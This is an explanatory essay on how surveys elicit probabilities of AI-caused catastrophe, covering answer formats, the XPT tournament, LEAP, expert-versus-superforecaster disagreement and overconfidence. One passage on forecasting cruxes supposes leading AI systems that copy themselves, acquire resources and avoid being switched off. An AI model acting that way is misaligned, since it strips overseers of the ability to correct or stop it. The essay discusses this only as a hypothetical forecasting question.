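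The number of possibilities people consider also affects their estimates. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people for the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Some read a wording that led them to think of only two possibilities, that Sunday would be the hottest day or that it wouldn't, and their estimates were pulled towards one in two. Others read a wording that brought all seven days to mind, which pulled their estimates towards one in seven. People seem to start by giving each possibility they have in mind an equal chance, and then adjust too little.

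If that account is right, uncertain respondents will lean towards 50% when the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and towards 20% when they divide 100% among five outcomes, as in ESPAI. The researchers' median for the worst outcome was 5%, so most of them did not simply divide the 100% evenly, though some who gave higher answers may have.

A menu also has a floor, and how much that distorts the result depends on which average is published. Suppose 60% of respondents believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million and 40% believe that it is 5%. If the menu stops at 0.01%, everyone in the larger group picks 0.01%. The exponents for one in a million, 0.01% and 5% are −6, −4 and −1.3, so the geometric mean changes as follows:

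Without a floor: 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × (−1.3) = −4.12, or 0.0076%

With a floor of 0.01%: 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−1.3) = −2.92, or 0.12%

| Floor | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.0001% | 0.0076% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1% | 1.9% |

The floor of 0.01% barely affects the mean, but it raises the median a hundredfold and the geometric mean about sixteenfold. With a floor of 1%, all three averages lie between 1% and 3%, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that most respondents thought the danger was negligible.

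If the proportions were reversed, with 40% of people answering one in a million and 60% answering 5%, the median would be 5% with or without a floor. A sample that splits nearly evenly can therefore have almost any median, depending on how a handful of people answer. This may be why the medians of Greenberg's two samples, which answered the same question, differed by a factor of 100,000.

Adding an option such as "less than 0.01%" shows how many people's estimates fall below the lowest number offered, but not how far below.

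### The three scenarios in LEAP

Asking people to choose from a list of scenarios can cause similar problems. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

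Even the slow scenario required a lot of progress by the standards of 2025. AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It could also write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's release. Robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The question had no option for less progress. A critic objected that calling such a world "slow" would lead respondents to expect more from AI than they otherwise would.

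One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The team hadn't designed the question to capture extreme outcomes, and adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If respondents disagree that much about the present, they can give the same answer while expecting very different things.

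The other problem was that the percentages were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. LEAP asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, which let the institute reward people for predicting others' answers. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. The institute first published these shares as probabilities, such as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

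Vote shares and probabilities can be far apart. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to receive 55% of the vote may think that the candidate is 90% likely to win. Likewise, an expert might feel sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. If respondents report the average vote share they expect, it works out as follows:

Expected share for "rapid" = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is not

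The predicted share of the panel who will call progress rapid equals P(rapid) if every panellist would recognise rapid progress and none would mistake anything else for it. Suppose instead that 80% of the panel would call progress rapid if it was, and 10% would if it wasn't. A predicted share of 23% then corresponds to a probability of about 19%, and a predicted share of 10% to a probability of zero.

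LEAP's team initially defended presenting the figures as probabilities, but by early December 2025 it had changed both the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This corrected the description of the result, but the experts' probabilities are still unknown because LEAP never asked for them.

### Verbal labels

Respondents who answer in words don't have to do any arithmetic, and the least restrictive format lets them use their own words entirely. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the top three possible causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Open questions like this avoid suggesting a danger that respondents had never considered, but they measure what comes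 to mind first, so a person who leaves AI out may still think it quite dangerous.

Randle and Eckersley put word labels on the numbers in their answer scale in a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. As *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* points out, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". The label for 2 in 10 was "Slight possibility", so a respondent who chose that phrase without looking closely at the number would be recorded as giving human extinction a 20% chance. In the survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, nearly twice the share in the survey where people typed percentages. The labels may have contributed to this difference, but the two surveys also differed in countries, year and recruitment.

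A probability given in words rather than numbers can mislead the people who have to act on it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recall in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

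US intelligence guidelines now assign a probability range to each of seven sets of phrases. The lowest range is 1% to 5%. An analyst who thought an event had a one in a million chance would have no phrase for it, and a reader who took the middle of the lowest range would assume 3%, which is 30,000 times the analyst's estimate.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much such rounding reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They sorted the forecasts into a few bins, replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the accuracy before and after. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36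 if it doesn't.

| Group | Average rise in Brier score with seven bins (2015 guidelines) | With three bins | With two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Three bins correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which indicate only that the writer thinks a claim is more likely true than not. Superforecasters lost the most because their original errors were small, and a few questions on which they were almost perfect inflate their average losses. Their median loss with two bins was 142%.

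With seven well-chosen bins, then, most people lose little accuracy on ordinary political questions, but this finding does not carry over to very small probabilities. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. Errors in forecasts near zero also barely change the Brier score. If an event does not happen, changing a forecast from one in a million to 3% adds only 0.0009 to the score, although someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would care a great deal about the difference.

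### "1 in X" and logarithmic scales

A "1 in X" blank lets respondents give small chances without using decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%. But it warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because readers may see the larger number and think that 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500. Respondents who estimate several risks in a row could make the same mistake. The format is also awkward for high probabilities, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99% likely would have to write "1 in 1.01".

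On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten takes up the same distance, so one in a million is as easy to mark as one in ten. In 2000, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues proposed a compromise that kept the familiar line from 0% to 100% but added a drawing of a magnifying glass over its lower end, which enlarged the part below 1% into a logarithmic scale. In *The Improbability Scale*, Ritchie (2005) wanted a scale for telling the public about very small chances, because people find it hard to compare expressions such as 10⁻⁴ and "one part in a thousand".

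Marking probabilities on any line leaves room for error. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who were asked to use a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with how little guidance it gave them, and they tended to space their marks to look neat. Neat spacing would be much worse on a logarithmic line, because it could turn a slight difference between two risks into a factor of ten or a hundred.

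The midpoint also causes trouble, because a respondent with no opinion may click there. On a logarithmic line from one in a billion to certainty, the middle is about 1 in 30,000, so that click would be recorded as firm scepticism. On an ordinary percentage scale, it would be recorded as 50%.

A log-odds scale gives someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe as much room as someone who is nearly certain of survival. It plots the logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so a chance of one in a million is at −6, 1% is at about −2, 50% is at 0 and 99% is at about +2. Few people have used such a scale, so its labels should be ordinary percentages and "1 in X" figures.

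### Combining the formats

For an AI catastrophe, asking people to type their answer and then check it avoids most of these problems. They type either a percentage or "1 in X", and the survey immediately shows the answer in the other form. Someone who types 1% sees "1 in 100" and can correct it. If someone types 0%, the survey asks whether they mean that the event is impossible or only that its chance is below some very small figure. If they mean the second, they give the figure. Anyone who types 50% can say whether they mean an even chance or have no idea.

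People who find it hard to choose a number could first decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 100, then 1 in 10,000, then 1 in a million, before choosing. The starting point may act as an anchor, so some randomly chosen respondents should begin at 1 in a million and work upwards. If the survey gives examples, it should vary the rarest one between groups. If the median answer is lower in groups shown a rarer example, that suggests respondents are ranking the danger against the examples instead of estimating its probability.

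Researchers can also test a format on questions with known answers, such as how many people die each year from lightning or falling refrigerators. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in early data from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but it was too soon to know whether this would last. A format that works for lightning may still fail for AI, because lightning deaths have a base rate, a known frequency in past cases. Karger proposed moving gradually toward questions without one, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when today's figures will still be relevant but technology may have changed the risk.

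## Choosing whom to ask

People who answer the same question in the same format still differ greatly, so wording and format cannot explain all the disagreement about AI. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability for extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Survey planners therefore have to decide whose answers to collect, and readers need to know how the respondents came to take part.

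| Group | What its members know | Why their answers may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How current systems work and how fast they are improving | People who think the technology is very dangerous may avoid building it |
| AI safety specialists | The arguments about loss of control, and how well safety methods work | Many entered the field because they already thought the danger was large |
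| Superforecasters | How often bold predictions fail, and how to put uncertainty into numbers | They earned the title on questions that closed within about two years |
| The public | Usually little about AI, though a random sample can represent a whole country | Their answers depend heavily on the wording and format |

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments while those who find the idea silly don't bother. A survey that questions everyone only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

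### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT set out to combine the knowledge of experts with the judgement of superforecasters. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. (Some summaries swap the two numbers.)

The organisers recruited experts through research labs, companies, think tanks and their professional networks. They also posted a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Karger, who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was a convenience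 sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to take part.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise its own again.

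Participants also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the outcome will not be known until 2100. The organisers set money aside for the most accurate forecasts on questions that would close by 2024 or 2030, and gave prizes to people whose teammates found their arguments most useful. For the long-run questions, they also rewarded participants for accurately predicting the experts' and superforecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger's team had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could soon be checked. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose reward depended on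 the real outcome, and both groups did better than people without a reward. The XPT's headline figures, however, are the participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward.

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. This is narrower than ESPAI's outcome, which included permanent disempowerment, so the XPT's figures for AI should be somewhat lower even if respondents hold the same views.

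| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

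For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in each field. The experts and the superforecasters gave almost the same answer for natural causes, where the history of asteroid impacts provides a base rate, so the experts did not exaggerate every small risk. Both groups also gave probabilities as low as 1 in 25,000 when they had evidence for them, which makes it less likely that the superforecasters wrote 0.38% merely because they were reluctant to write a smaller number.

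The groups gave fairly similar dates for the arrival of advanced AI, with a median of 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They differed more about its effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Most of their optimism must therefore have been about what would happen after such AI arrived. In the debates, the less worried participants had more faith that researchers would align AI with human values, and that governments or companies would hold back risky systems.

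### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on even this change, because news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts.

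A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This makes the change over time hard to interpret, because a median can fall when people with high estimates leave. Karger thought that most of those who left would not have changed their minds much.

Karger described some of the debates as excellent and others as like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Participants complained afterwards that a single forecast could take 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more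 worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though participants saw only a small part of the tournament.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because the answers would come too late to embarrass them. If they had weighed faint clues about the distant future without bias, they should have learned something from each other. In support of this explanation, strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

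The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. They may have better judgement, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is 30% will probably do badly at this task whether or not 30% is right.

Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wondered whether the result meant that anyone with a higher estimate should lower it. He lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%, and noted that neither the experts nor the superforecasters had deferred to the other group.

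### Which group predicted AI better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did on 38 shorter-run questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Three of the questions were about the best scores AI systems would reach on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

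| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

One surprise at 2.3% proves little, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The evidence in the experts' favour is probably much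 nearer to a factor of three or four than to 65.

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

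Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The average member of either group easily beat the educated members of the public whom the institute also surveyed. The typical score in that public sample would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

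The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and found no significant correlation for AI or any other danger. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

These results weaken the argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% should be trusted over experts' estimates because of their good records, since their record was worse on the questions closest to the subject. The results also count against any low estimate that depends on AI improving slowly. But the superforecasters' estimate depended on that only in part, since it rose no higher than 1% when they supposed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Underestimating a test score is also a different mistake from underestimating the chance that a capable system kills everyone, because someone could have predicted the month of the Olympiad medal without knowing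 whether people can control AI.

Waiting for the long-run questions to close won't settle which group forecasts better either. Superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and experts gave it 3%. If humanity survives, the two groups will have given that outcome 99.62% and 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so seven more decades of survival would only slightly favour the superforecasters. Predictions about earlier steps are more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists, and experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine.

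### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Critics of the XPT suspected that a more focused debate among better-informed people would have brought the two sides together. In April and May 2023, the institute tried this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants.

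Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, held video calls and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Afterwards, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project: politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March.

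The organisers picked people from the two ends of the debate, so neither 0.1% nor 25% represents the views of any larger group. They wanted to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Participants estimated how likely each of dozens of events was to happen by 2030, and said how they would revise their estimate of catastrophe if it did.

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, their estimate should fall very slightly, because a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

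0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

News that would greatly change the sceptics' estimates can therefore have very little expected effect on them, because they think it will almost certainly never come. When the concerned group's expected changes are included, the crux would reduce the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 by 2030. That figure is for a single question, and several surprises in the same direction might move people much further. It also assumes people know how they would react to news, and Karger had seen no good data on whether they do.

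The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline figures. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group thought there was an 88% chance. They disagreed about how much longer AI would take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction.

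The groups came closest to agreeing when the organisers extended the deadline to 1,000 years and widened the outcome from extinction to include AI causing the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Karger concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the deadline and the outcome changed together. If the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 reflected a constant yearly risk, the total over 1,000 years would be only about 1.5%. Most of their 30% must come either from a danger that rises steeply after 2100 or from disasters that fall short of an existential catastrophe. To find out which, the organisers would have had to ask about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years and about the wider set of disasters by 2100. Even so,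 it would be wrong to describe these sceptics as thinking AI is harmless. Some of them regarded a 1% risk as high and thought it called for the same policies as a 25% risk.

### Safety leaders and a lecture audience

Specialists in AI safety give much higher figures than the XPT's experts. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI, and nine people answered 70% or more.

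The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so 25% is not an estimate for AI alone. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed power to successors that shared its values.

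A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, had given them essays by prominent people in the same circle, and had then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. One of the organisers accepted that the participants tended to share that outlook, but replied that many had formed their opinions long before and had probably answered before reading the essays. Even if the essays had no effect, people who think the danger is one in a million are unlikely to make a career of preventing it. The survey is therefore good evidence of what leaders in the field believe, but poor evidence of what a neutral person would conclude after learning what they know.

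*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study from March 2026, came closer to testing how the arguments affect newcomers. The physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%.

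| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers more after an hour with Soares than the superforecasters had after four months of debate. This pattern makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. But the study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, or that heard nothing and answered twice. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to Soares, who was also one of the study's two authors, and the drop among the experts comes from two people.

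Before the talk, attendees who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. But among the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those more familiar with the subject tended to be more concerned. The results probably differ because few people attend a talk with such a title unless they already think it might be right, so newcomers who were unconcerned didn't come.

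### A larger panel, and AI systems as forecasters

LEAP has a larger expert panel than the XPT had, and its answers are more recent. In 2026 its organisers asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause one by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

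Both figures correspond to a risk of roughly 0.08% a year. If that rate continued, the risk by 2100 would be about 6%, half of what the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 for a similar event and three times what its superforecasters gave. Experts have not necessarily become less worried since then, because the rate may well change and the panels consist of different people. Still, a group of AI experts in 2026 gave figures far below those of the safety leaders, even after four years of rapid progress in AI. Some of that difference arises because the groups were asked about different outcomes, and people could permanently lose control of the future without a tenth of them dying.

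The institute has also begun to ask AI systems. In September 2026 it launched a public dashboard on which several leading language models forecast catastrophic risks and update their figures automatically. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, at a small fraction of the cost and time. Nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, and the same is true of superforecasters' skill. AI forecasters do not drop out or decline to take part. But they learned from text written by people, including published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with a human group is weak evidence that the group is right.

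### Who is missing from each sample

Selection probably raised the XPT experts' figures in some ways and lowered them in others. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement's members tend to worry about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that experts also need an unusual openness to strange ideas to join such an odd project, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby. But Karger thought the most worried experts might have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the danger than forecasting it.

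The superforecasters known to have refused, by contrast, were skeptics. Three told Karger that they would not take part because they did not think the risks were real and would rather do crosswords or read. Adding three answers near zero to the 89 would hardly move the median, but others may have declined for the same reason without saying so. If they did, the median among all superforecasters could be below 0.38%.

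Other skilled forecasters gave higher figures. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, Metaculus users said 6%, compared with 2% in the XPT, and by mid-2023 they had raised that to 15%. Alexander suspected that the site attracts people who already worry about such dangers. The institute asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and most kept their old answers.

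Kestin and Soares point out that selection among AI researchers runs in the opposite direction from selection among safety specialists, because people who expect AI to go well are more likely to choose a career building it. ESPAI at least began with a defined population, which made it possible to check for such bias, while the XPT had none. Karger would now start with about 2,000 people chosen by a stated rule, draw a sample from them, and ask far fewer questions in a single survey instead of a four-month tournament.

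Averaging the groups' estimates does not remove these biases. Karger warned that the truth need not lie between the experts and the superforecasters, because both could be too high or both too low. Organisers would do better to ask each group about the part it knows best, such as AI researchers about when a capability will arrive and safety specialists about how often a particular control method fails, and to publish the groups' overall estimates separately. They can also ask everyone who declines to take part for one number and one reason, which would take little time.

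## Testing a one-in-a-million claim against the record of past predictions

No group of experts or forecasters gave a median close to one in a million for a catastrophe caused by AI. Some critics of the 2015 calculator did give figures that low, one of them just for the arrival of human-level AI. Scott Alexander answered them in "On Overconfidence", an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He examined such figures by checking how often people who claim that much certainty turn out to be wrong, which doesn't require waiting until 2100.

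### Twenty-seven volumes and a million-dollar bet

If a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is well calibrated, about one in a million similar claims will be mistaken. Few people can picture that many claims, so Alexander imagined them in print. At 25 predictions to a page, a 1,500-page book, about the length of *War and Peace*, would hold 37,500, so a million would fill nearly 27 such books. All the predictions would be about the next century of science and technology, for example that nobody will find a simple geoengineering fix for global warming. A critic whose one-in-a-million figure was justified could make all of these predictions and expect to get only one wrong.

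Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier made the same argument using spoken statements instead of printed ones. He calculated in *Infinite Certainty* that someone who makes one assertion every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day would need about a year to make a million of them.

Alexander allowed at most one error in the 27 volumes, which is slightly too strict. If the million claims are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors is 37% and the chance of two or more is 26%. Predictions about technology also tend to fail together. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that science will advance much faster than expected, and that 1,000 of the predictions would then be wrong. The expected number of errors is still one, but 999 times out of 1,000 the books contain none. A few mistakes would therefore not refute the one-in-a-million figure,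 though hundreds of mistakes on unrelated subjects would.

He also proposed a bet. Each time a person makes a claim with this much certainty, they win $1 if they are right and lose $1 million if they are wrong. With an error rate of one in a million, they break even:

0.999999 × $1 − 0.000001 × $1,000,000 ≈ $0

Someone who is wrong once in ten thousand claims would lose about $99 per claim on average. Alexander expected people to take the bet on the sun rising tomorrow but not on the course of AI over a century. Their reluctance would prove little, because losing $1 million would ruin most people, and a cautious person would refuse even a fair bet at those stakes. The bet is more useful for showing how much a single error costs.

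Alexander then compared the critic's figure with the probabilities of two specific routes to human-level AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that they would then invent human-level AI within the century. This route alone has a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times the critic's total. The second route relies on the theory that a rat's brain contains the hard part of the design and that the rest is mostly scale. If that theory has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of matching a rat this century, this route has a probability of one in 100.

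Anyone who claims the chance of catastrophe is one in a million must give every such route a chance of one in a million or less. Alexander's inputs are guesses, and a critic could object that 1% is just the smallest number people are used to giving. The critic would still need a reason to put each route 10,000 times lower, including routes nobody has thought of yet.

### How often people are wrong when they are certain

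The error rates in Alexander's essay go back to experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977. The psychologist Scott Plous describes them in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first experiment, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and rated their confidence from 0.5 to 1. When they were completely sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time. (Absinthe is a liqueur, but many people confuse it with amethyst.)

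The second experiment used odds because a scale that ends at 1 gives people no way to distinguish strong confidence from near certainty. For each of more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, participants chose the one that killed more people in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. The odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but not above that.

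| Stated odds of being right | Errors if the odds were accurate | Actual errors | Errors according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | about 20% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | about 17% | not given |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 10% to 15% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% to 15% | 5% |

The figure for 1,000 to 1 comes from a repeat of the experiment in which participants first heard a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities. The range of 10% to 15% covers all answers with odds from 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1.

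Alexander's summary therefore understates the participants' overconfidence. He concluded that people who claim million-to-one certainty are 50,000 times as confident as they should be, but the error rates that Plous reports give a factor of 100,000 to 150,000. This correction strengthens his argument, though the exact factor is less informative than the way errors level off. Between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, the stated odds rose a hundredfold while accuracy stayed at 85% to 90%, so people who gave the higher odds may have felt surer but were hardly more likely to be right.

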